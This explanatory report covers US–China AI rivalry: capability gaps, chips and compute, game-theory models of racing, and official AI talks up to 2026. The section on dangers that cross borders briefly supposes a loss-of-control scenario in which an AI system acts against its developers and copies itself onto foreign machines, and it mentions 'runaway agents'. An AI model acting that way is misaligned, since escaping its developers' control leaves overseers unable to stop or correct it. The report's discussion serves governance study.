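# Great-power competition and the coordination of AI governance

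## Who leads in AI, and what would they have to coordinate?

Most work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, happens in the United States and China. The two countries are also the main parties to great-power competition, the rivalry between the strongest states for military, economic and political advantage. Both keep racing to build stronger models while voicing concern about the risks, as the Associated Press reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

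The governments could coordinate by talking to each other about AI, sharing information on how to keep it safe, or jointly restraining its development. How much a government would give up in each case depends a good deal on whether it is ahead, and by how much.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

One common measure of AI capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). A single benchmark stops being useful once every good model scores near 100%, so Epoch AI fits one statistical model to all the scores. It infers how hard each benchmark is from the AI models tested on more than one, then places every AI model on the same scale. Epoch AI chose the units arbitrarily, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the American company Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025,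 at 150. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

The estimated gap in months depends on which models are compared. Qwen3-Max, released by the Chinese company Alibaba in September 2025, scored about 145, between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (144, March 2025) and OpenAI's o3 (147, April 2025). It was therefore six months behind by one comparison and five by the other. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 prefers to draw smooth lines through each country's releases and measure the distance between the lines. Whichever method is used, the scores may be biased because developers can tune a model to do well on known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that this tuning is more aggressive among makers of open-weight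 models, whose trained parameters are public so that anyone can run and modify them. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the true gap may be wider than the index scores indicate.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives a rather different impression, stating that the gap between the top American and Chinese models has "closed almost completely". Much of the press coverage relied on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 Arena points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000. By March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and a model from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had 1,464. The Next Web (2026) gave that difference as 2.7%, and in October China Daily, in *China narrowing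 AI gap with US* (2026), put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record.

The percentage deserves little weight because Arena scores, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero point, and only the differences between them are meaningful. A 39-point lead implies that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time, compared with about 85% for a 300-point lead. The gap did narrow, but it was a gap in how much people liked the models' answers.

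Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, finished above Anthropic's recent flagship on Arena's text ranking at a 40% lower cost. Axios's *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead might have collapsed. A week later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests frontier models but does not regulate them, published a joint test of the model's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 trailed the best American models on these harder tasks. It got on average to step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models got to step 28.5. The testers also asked it to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never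 achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, which the best American models managed on 20 of the 41. The tests were preliminary, covered only one field, and were run with the American models' safeguards switched off.

Most other estimates from 2026 put the gap at four to eight months. In April, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the frontier. On 70 narrow hacking tasks, UK AISI found that the same model matched an American one released five months earlier, and that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, matched American ones from four months earlier. UK AISI's overall range was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models from any country have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January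 2026.

By December the gap seemed to be widening again. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), cited a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth with 47. Part of the widening comes from a change in the tests, which the firm revised in late October. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version. 祁 thinks the new version, which includes more real software engineering and scientific research, exposes a weakness that the older tests missed. That fits the Kimi K3 results from July, but it does not show how much of the widening is new.

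### Compute, chips, people and use

The American lead looks larger in compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Epoch AI's rough estimates for 2025 are that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, while training the Chinese model Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10²⁵, about a thirtieth as many. A laboratory with less compute finds it harder to run experiments, train bigger models and serve many users, as Epoch AI explains, but it can make up part of the difference by using its compute more efficiently. Chinese companies are unlikely to close the rest of the gap soon by spending more. Five American technology companies planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it for AI infrastructure, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Six leading Chinese AI companies together earn roughly a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according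 to research that Stewart (2026) summarised in *The Epoch Brief*.

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them. The Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon, and TSMC in Taiwan does most of the advanced fabrication. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps on dozens of kinds of machine, some of which cost nearly $400 million each, according to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*. China refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths, which makers of chips, magnets and precision machinery need. The finished chips go into data centres, which need a great deal of electricity. China is trying to build at home a supply chain that now spans Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. Phenicie's *Introduction to AI chip making in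 China* calls this task formidable. The United States and China can therefore put pressure on each other, Washington with export controls on chips and chipmaking machines and Beijing with controls on minerals.

A cut in chip supplies would hurt China more than the United States. Stewart reported an Epoch AI estimate that $15.20 of every $1,000 buyers in China spend on finished goods and services ends up with chipmakers, compared with $5.70 in the United States. But AI is moving into robots and other machines, and China is becoming the place where companies assemble them. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) warns that this could make the United States and others newly reliant on Chinese suppliers.

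Talent is harder to rank. According to Stanford figures reported in The Next Web, China produces 23.2% of the world's AI publications and 69.7% of its AI patents, and the flow of AI specialists into the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. China also accounts for 41% of the top papers, according to a summary in Caixin Global (2026). Patent counts are a poor guide to quality, and American laboratories already employ many researchers despite the smaller inflow. Still, it is hard to conclude from these figures that Chinese developers lack people.

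The United States and China lead in different kinds of AI deployment. American companies sell far more AI services, while China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in adoption but were contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese AI. Revenue figures probably miss some of that use, because anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its maker.

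Other states matter mostly for something other than frontier models:

- The United Kingdom is home to the headquarters of Google DeepMind, which an American company owns, and to AISI, one of the most experienced government testers.
- The European Union has ASML, a large market with its own AI law, and the French developer Mistral, whose models have scored well below the frontier.
- Russia has no frontier developer and limited access to advanced chips. It counts as a military and nuclear power.
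- India has a great many engineers and users, and no frontier laboratory so far.
- The Gulf states, chiefly the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, have capital and cheap energy, and are building very large data centres.

### Dangers that cross borders

Leading states might need each other because some of the harm AI could do would not stay in the country where it began.

Cyberattacks are the most immediate of these dangers. In June 2026 leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were months away from sharply accelerating cyber threats, as Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 carried out the complete network attack in one of ten attempts, which is enough to threaten a small, badly defended organisation. Its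 safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot had also scheduled an open-weight release of the model. A company can repair a closed model if someone gets around its safeguards, but nobody can recall open weights, as The Next Web noted in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. One company's decision to publish therefore affects every country. This applies to American developers too, since OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025.

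A model that gave competent help with making a dangerous pathogen would similarly put every country at risk, since epidemics cross borders. Users can strip the guardrails from an open-weight model, removing one of the barriers to both biological and cyber misuse, as Semafor observed in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. Such a system might copy itself onto machines abroad, and the government of the country where it started would probably know first. The remaining danger is that a military accident, such as software misreading a radar track or an autonomous drone firing on the wrong ship, could start a fight that neither government chose.

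A government can reduce some of these risks by itself, by protecting its own power grid and hospitals and testing the models its own companies build. It has much less influence over whether a foreign laboratory publishes a dangerous model or loses control of one. It also can't find out whether a strange incident at sea was a malfunction unless the other country involved responds when contacted.

### Three forms of coordination

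Communication is the least demanding form of coordination between rivals, because each side decides what to disclose and can stop talking at any time. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and the two countries' leaders returned to the subject at their 2026 summits. A more specific form of communication is an incident channel, an agreed line for one government to tell another about a serious AI accident or attack.

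Exchanging safety information is a bigger commitment, because nobody can take information back once they have shared it. Britain and the United States did so in their joint test of Kimi K3, but it was easier for them because they are close allies. The same exchange is awkward between rivals, because a detailed account of how a model's safeguards fail helps both the people repairing them and anyone who wants to break them.

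Mutual restraint is usually the hardest form of coordination, though some secrets would be harder to share than some promises would be to make. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That limit on use was easy to accept because neither government had shown any wish to hand the decision to a machine. A limit on development would be much harder to accept. If American laboratories stopped for six months and Chinese ones did not, the United States would lose most of its lead, which averages seven months. If both stopped, China would be agreeing to stay second for the time being. Each government would also have to make its own companies comply. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier firms in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China.

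Diplomats use "Track 1" for talks between governments, such as the Geneva meeting. "Track 2" refers to talks between scientists, former officials and other private experts, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023. Track 2 participants can discuss ideas that no official could yet propose, and can stay in contact when governments are not speaking. They cannot commit a government, so an agreement to restrain AI development would eventually have to be negotiated through Track 1.

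## Why do rivals facing a shared danger still race?

Two governments can agree that a race is dangerous, wish that neither had entered it, and still keep racing. Political scientists worked out most of the reasons long before modern AI, with warships and nuclear missiles in mind.

### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so both arm. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) traced the problem to the lack of any authority that could enforce promises between states. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but before the First World War, any British navy big enough to protect the country's shipping could also cut Germany off from its colonies and trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, the British thought it was meant for use against them.

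Jervis argues that the security dilemma is driven most strongly by each state's fear that it will hold back while its rival does not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. American officials and scientists debated the hydrogen bomb in these terms. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet bomb would make catastrophe "all but certain". Much of the American argument about AI depends on a similar estimate of how bad it would be to fall behind for a while.

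Jervis expected the dilemma to be milder where defence is easier than attack, and where defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. With AI, they often look the same. A model that finds software flaws helps both defenders who want to repair them and attackers who want to break in, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whichever group it serves. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, and predicted that the line between its civilian and military uses would be blurry.

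### Adding a shared danger

Suppose two states must each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. If both show restraint, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other shows restraint and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. So both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

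Nothing in those numbers stands for the danger of AI itself. Now let each state that races add a 10% chance of a disaster that costs both sides D. One racer lowers both states' expected payoffs by 0.1 × D, and two racers lower them by 0.2 × D. (The two disasters are separate events, so both could happen.) One state's expected payoffs are then:

| Cost of a disaster (D) | Both restrain | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
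|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 |

Whatever the other side does, racing earns a state 1 point more than restraint, before counting the danger, and adds 0.1 × D to that state's own expected losses. Restraint is therefore the better choice once D exceeds 10. Neither state would then need a treaty, because each would hold back even if the other raced.

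When D is below 10, the danger makes the outcome worse without changing either state's choice. At D = 9 both states still race, and each ends up with 0.2 instead of 3. Each state counts the risk its racing creates for itself but ignores the equal risk it creates for its rival.

The two sides may also disagree about the danger. Suppose the first state believes that D is 20 and the second believes that it is 5. The first restrains itself because it expects racing to make things worse. The second races because it expects 3.5 from racing alone and only 3 from mutual restraint, which leaves the first expecting −1. The first would gain a great deal by persuading the second that D is 20, because both would then restrain themselves and get 3. But the second has reason to be suspicious, since a rival with no worries about AI would also want its competitor to slow down and might issue the same warnings.

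States may race even when they agree that the danger is great. *Nuclear fallacy*, from the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first. Changing one payoff reproduces this. Suppose D stays at 20 for both states, but a state left behind would be at the winner's mercy and so gets −3 before any disaster instead of 1. A state still does better to restrain if its rival restrains, getting 3 rather than 2, but it now does better to race if its rival races, getting −2 rather than −5. Each state should then restrain only if it thinks the other is at least 75% likely to do the same.

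### When restraint depends on trust

In a stag hunt, a game named after a story of Rousseau's, each side wants to do what the other does. In the story, the hunters catch a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing.

In a simple model of the race, each state gets 4 if both restrain and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 1. If a state expects the other to restrain, it does better by restraining too, so its only reason to race is the fear that the other side will. If the other side restrains with probability p, the expected payoff is 4p + (1 − p) from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing. Restraint is therefore the better choice when p is above 50%.

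That threshold depends on how badly a state fares if it restrains itself and its rival does not. If it gets 0 instead of 1, it needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will also restrain itself. If it gets 1.5, one-third is enough. A country that improves its cyber defences has less to fear from a rival that cheats, so it can accept an agreement it would otherwise have refused, even though its rival is no more trustworthy than before.

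Jervis gave several reasons why hunters who all want the stag may still fail to catch it. One of them might misunderstand the situation, be unable to resist a rabbit, or suspect that another hunter is unreliable. Voicing that suspicion makes the others more likely to leave the hunt. Governments can also overlook the option of cooperating. Jervis quoted a 1903 British army memorandum on building railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one, and if both did, but not if neither did.

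It matters which of the two games the United States and China are playing, because trust does not help in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would race even if it were certain the other would hold back. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, provided that racing is each side's best choice whatever others do and that everyone would be better off under general restraint. Nobody can measure those payoffs, and officials in the same government may well disagree about them.

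### Relative gains

The states in these examples care only about their own payoffs. Realists, who think that states must protect themselves because nobody else will, expect a state to care about its rival's payoff too. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) made this the centre of a dispute with liberal theorists, who believed that international institutions could help states work together. He argued that they had misunderstood why anarchy makes cooperation hard. In passages that Lieshout quotes, Grieco says that a state's fundamental goal in any relationship is to stop others from advancing in relative capability. It will stay out of an arrangement, or leave it, if its partners are gaining more, even when its own gains are large.

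Concern about relative position can turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, even if the technology and its dangers stay the same. Suppose each state adds to its payoff a fraction k of its lead over its rival, or subtracts the same fraction of its rival's lead. Racing alone, which gives a state 3 and its rival 1, is then worth 3 + 2k. When k is above one half, this is more than the 4 each state gets from mutual restraint, so a state does better by racing even if its rival holds back.

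Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell replied that the strength of this effect depends on circumstances. In Snidal's model, relative gains matter most when there are only two states. With several, a state that refuses a good deal may fall behind all the others that accept it. Powell argued that the problem depends on whether states could use force. If war would do them little enough harm to be a real option, a state can use its larger gain to attack its partner, and cooperation breaks down. If war would be too damaging to contemplate, states can accept a partner gaining more. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco answered that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. He thought Powell's model was constructive but said it left out other reasons for states to be sensitive to relative gains.

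Snidal's point gives little reason for optimism about frontier AI, where only two states lead. Powell's is more useful because it focuses on what a rival could do with its gain. Advice on keeping terrorists from using a chatbot to design a pathogen would give neither side much it could use against the other, but a pause that kept China in second place might have great military value for the United States.

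### Promises about the future

Even if two states both want restraint today, each has to worry that the other will change course later. Jervis observed that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors, since minds change and new people come to power. In the United States, for example, one of President Trump's first acts on returning to office was to rescind President Biden's order requiring basic safety reports from AI companies (Arbel and Tokson 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). China's leadership changes less often, but no outside authority could hold it to a promise either.

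Repetition can make up for some of this. If the two states play the original prisoner's dilemma every year, each can hold back until the other races, and then race for good. A state that cheats then gets 4 instead of 3 in the first year and 2 instead of 3 in every later year. It gains nothing by cheating if the game has at least a 50% chance each year of continuing into the next. If cheating goes unnoticed for two years, the required chance rises to 71%. That is a reason to want inspections, though inspectors may also learn a state's secrets.

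The threat of retaliation deters cheating only if there will be time to carry it out. A government that expects AI to settle the contest permanently within a year or two has little reason to fear retaliation afterwards, and its rival knows this.

*The IAEA Solution*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a pact that would need no enforcer because each state would lose by breaking it. The state that is behind gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares some of its other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the closest precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up the bomb receive help with civilian nuclear technology. The pact works only sometimes, and when the rewards for being ahead are high, whether it works depends on the size of the gap between the two sides.

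### Is it safer to know how close a rival is?

In the examples so far, a state either races or does not. Real developers also decide how careful to be while racing, with some idea of how their rivals are doing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models this decision.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, disaster strikes everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams, so at an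 enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its safety a little is more likely to win, and more likely to ruin everything if it does. Armstrong and colleagues worked out the safety levels at which no team could do better by changing its own. They did so for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

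| Teams | Enmity | µ | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The risk is lowest in every case when teams do not know their own capability. Such a team has as good a chance of winning as any other and does not want to waste it by being reckless. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind. If µ is large, the top two teams are close more often than all the teams are weak, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. When enmity is low and µ is small, private knowledge can be more dangerous, as in the last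 row.

In this model, adding teams usually increases the danger. This is a problem for AI, where the teams could be companies as well as countries. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger in the model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects.

In an earlier model of the race, the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Two states compete, and a number called decisiveness, m, determines how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state that is ahead by 0.5 after accounting for safety has a 62% chance of winning if m is 1 and a 95% chance if m is 6. Decisiveness is low when nobody is sure how to build the technology, and high when the work is mostly improving something that already exists.

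Greater decisiveness generally makes the race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety is more likely to win it. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. States that can see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are closely matched and drop their precautions. The calming effect is stronger when luck matters enough, making public knowledge of capabilities safer than private knowledge, but public knowledge can be more dangerous when small leads settle the outcome. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with capabilities of up to 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the switch comes at a decisiveness (m) of 6.

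An extension of the model drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, each state's safety effort can fall to 55% of its level under that assumption, because some of the benefit now goes to a rival that may win. This version seems closer to frontier AI than one with a single dangerous launch at the end, since companies in both countries release powerful models during the race.

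In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000. Better information might have prevented that build-up. It might also have stopped the race for the atomic bomb, since Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to promote the weapon had he known that Germany would fail to make one. But information can also speed up a race. The launch of the first Soviet satellite showed the Americans that they were close behind, and they accelerated their programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, and they concede that decisiveness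 is difficult to measure, so the cases cannot count as a test of the model.

A related model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, examines the state that is behind. If that state is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, it waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. When the two states are very hostile to each other, a wider gap between them makes the race more dangerous, according to a summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues. A larger American lead would therefore not necessarily be safer.

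American and Chinese developers can test each other's released models but know much less about the unreleased ones. American models lead by an average of seven months, and whether that makes the race close depends on what could happen in that time. News that Chinese models are catching up could make both sides more reckless if a seven-month lead is enough to decide the race, but should do less harm if the lead matters little.

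### Is there a race at all?

Arbel and Tokson think that a lead in AI decides very little, because the race has no finish line. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but military AI will keep improving. Knowledge also spreads so quickly that a leader who speeds up helps its followers speed up too. In September 2024, OpenAI showed with its o1 model that AI could solve harder problems by reasoning at length before answering. The company said little about its methods, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

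Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads do last. A few countries have stayed ahead in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades, thanks to their factories and to skills that are hard to write down. AI that improves itself is a bigger problem for their argument, because it could turn a small lead into a lasting one. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this, but if they are wrong, the contest could be decisive.

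Other critics focus on the talk of a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race, including the temptation to cut corners. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), challenging the idea that the United States and China are racing towards a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that the winner could dominate everyone else. He called this a dangerous fiction and warned that it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Contributors to *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, have since made a similar case.

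Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, gives evidence about China's AI plans. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, aims to spread AI through the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to centralise the country's compute, which a state project to build AGI would require. Some of the American alarm came from people with something to sell. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales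 pitch.

This is fairly good evidence that the Chinese government was not running a crash programme to build AGI, but weaker evidence about Chinese companies. Transformer acknowledges that the heads of several, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. It points out that these companies invest a fraction of what Western laboratories do, but they have less capital and fewer advanced chips, so low spending does not prove a lack of ambition.

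Those who take the race seriously can reply that the rivalry is real whatever anyone calls it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves wrote that the rhetoric "reflects real shifts in strategy". *Killer Apps* (CNAS, 2019), which criticises the arms-race narrative, notes that China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and China's responses keep escalating. A Chinese company that cannot buy the chips it wants because of those controls is in a contest with the United States, even if its managers have never thought of AI as a race.

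Both sides of this dispute can be right, because the influence of a story depends on which game the states are playing. In the stag hunt above, a state that thinks its rival is 60% likely to show restraint will do the same. If speeches and headlines lower its estimate to 40%, it will race. Its rival will then have good reason to race too, and each will have the proof of bad intentions that it lacked before. Arbel and Tokson think race talk "manufactures" a security dilemma in this way. In a prisoner's dilemma, the states would race regardless of the speeches, but the speeches could still affect how carefully they raced. A government that believes even the smallest lead will decide everything has more reason to cut corners, whether or not that belief is correct.

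Even if American officials stopped using the word "race", their Chinese counterparts would still face the export controls and would probably judge American intentions by those.

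## What have official US–China talks on AI achieved?

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in May 2024. By early December 2026, their governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither had said publicly who would run the channel or what would count as an incident. The talks had also produced two understandings about military AI, reached in Lima in 2024 and Shenzhen in 2026, but little else.

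### Geneva, May 2024

At a summit in California in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. The National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American delegation. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation.

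Both governments called the talks constructive, but their accounts emphasized different issues. The White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said it had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry, and that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI.

The two sides never held a second round, and there are conflicting accounts of why. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in mid-2026, argues that the channel did not survive the change of president in Washington mainly because of staffing on both sides. The generalists from diplomacy and the National Security Council who ran it, the paper argues, lacked the technical capacity to assess frontier models and had no authority over them. By contrast, according to an account from the Carnegie Endowment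 for International Peace, a Washington think tank, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who wanted relief from export controls.

The two accounts may disagree partly because they count different people. Asia Society names the heads of the delegations, but a delegation led by a White House official can still include engineers. The accounts also disagree about who or what was at fault, and the dates favour Carnegie's version. Biden stayed in office for eight months after Geneva, long enough for another meeting, so the change of president can't be the whole explanation. If the Chinese government had come to talk about chips and got nothing, it would have had little reason to return. It may also have been waiting for the American election.

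Chinese officials had a case for raising chips at a meeting about safety, since Washington was asking them to cooperate on a technology while trying to keep them from buying the hardware for it. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, is much less sympathetic. He expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommends narrow talks with maximum pressure through export controls. If Carnegie's account of Geneva is right, that pressure could give China a reason to bargain, as McGuire hopes, or to stay away again.

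Some former American officials think talks are worth having even if they produce no agreement, because Washington would gain insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Because this argument is public, it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

### Beijing, May 2026

AI returned to the official agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), issued two days after the visit ended, announced that the countries would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Two days later, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington issued no matching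 statement, which Asia Society took as an early sign that the two sides were not equally ready.

That may read too much into it. The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, noted that Guo was confirming earlier remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. So officials of both governments had mentioned the dialogue publicly, though only Beijing had formally announced it.

Specialists disagreed about the value of the talks. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert views collected at Stanford University, gave a more doubtful assessment of the new channels.

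### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September for the eighth round of their trade consultations. China's commerce ministry announced afterwards that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). It was the first within the trade talks, as the two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva two years earlier.

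Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue, including an emergency hotline. He wanted to start work on protocols for the main risks, among them runaway agents (AI programs acting outside their developers' control) and hostile non-state groups. He also expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞) report *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

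Asia Society had written that where each government housed the dialogue would show how it thought about AI, and both gave it to their trade negotiators. Bessent is close to Trump and He Lifeng sits on the Politburo, so either can take a proposal to his country's leader, but neither runs an agency that tests AI models. Having AI on the same agenda as tariffs and chips also tempts each side to trade concessions on one for concessions on another, and a dispute over tariffs could end talks about AI accidents.

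Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September. The next morning Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China's position was the same, and that the Department of Justice was America's guardrail. Hours later Xi stood beside him and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump's public position did not match his government's private diplomacy, because his Treasury Secretary had just proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents. Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’* that Chinese officials, in their account of the talks, said the two sides could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

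At first, the summit seemed to have produced no written terms on AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, reported that it had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, on 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet, and Beijing published its version the next day. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the American terms, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave the Chinese terms in four sentences.

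| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Terminology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | Xinhua's bulletin has only "artificial intelligence" |

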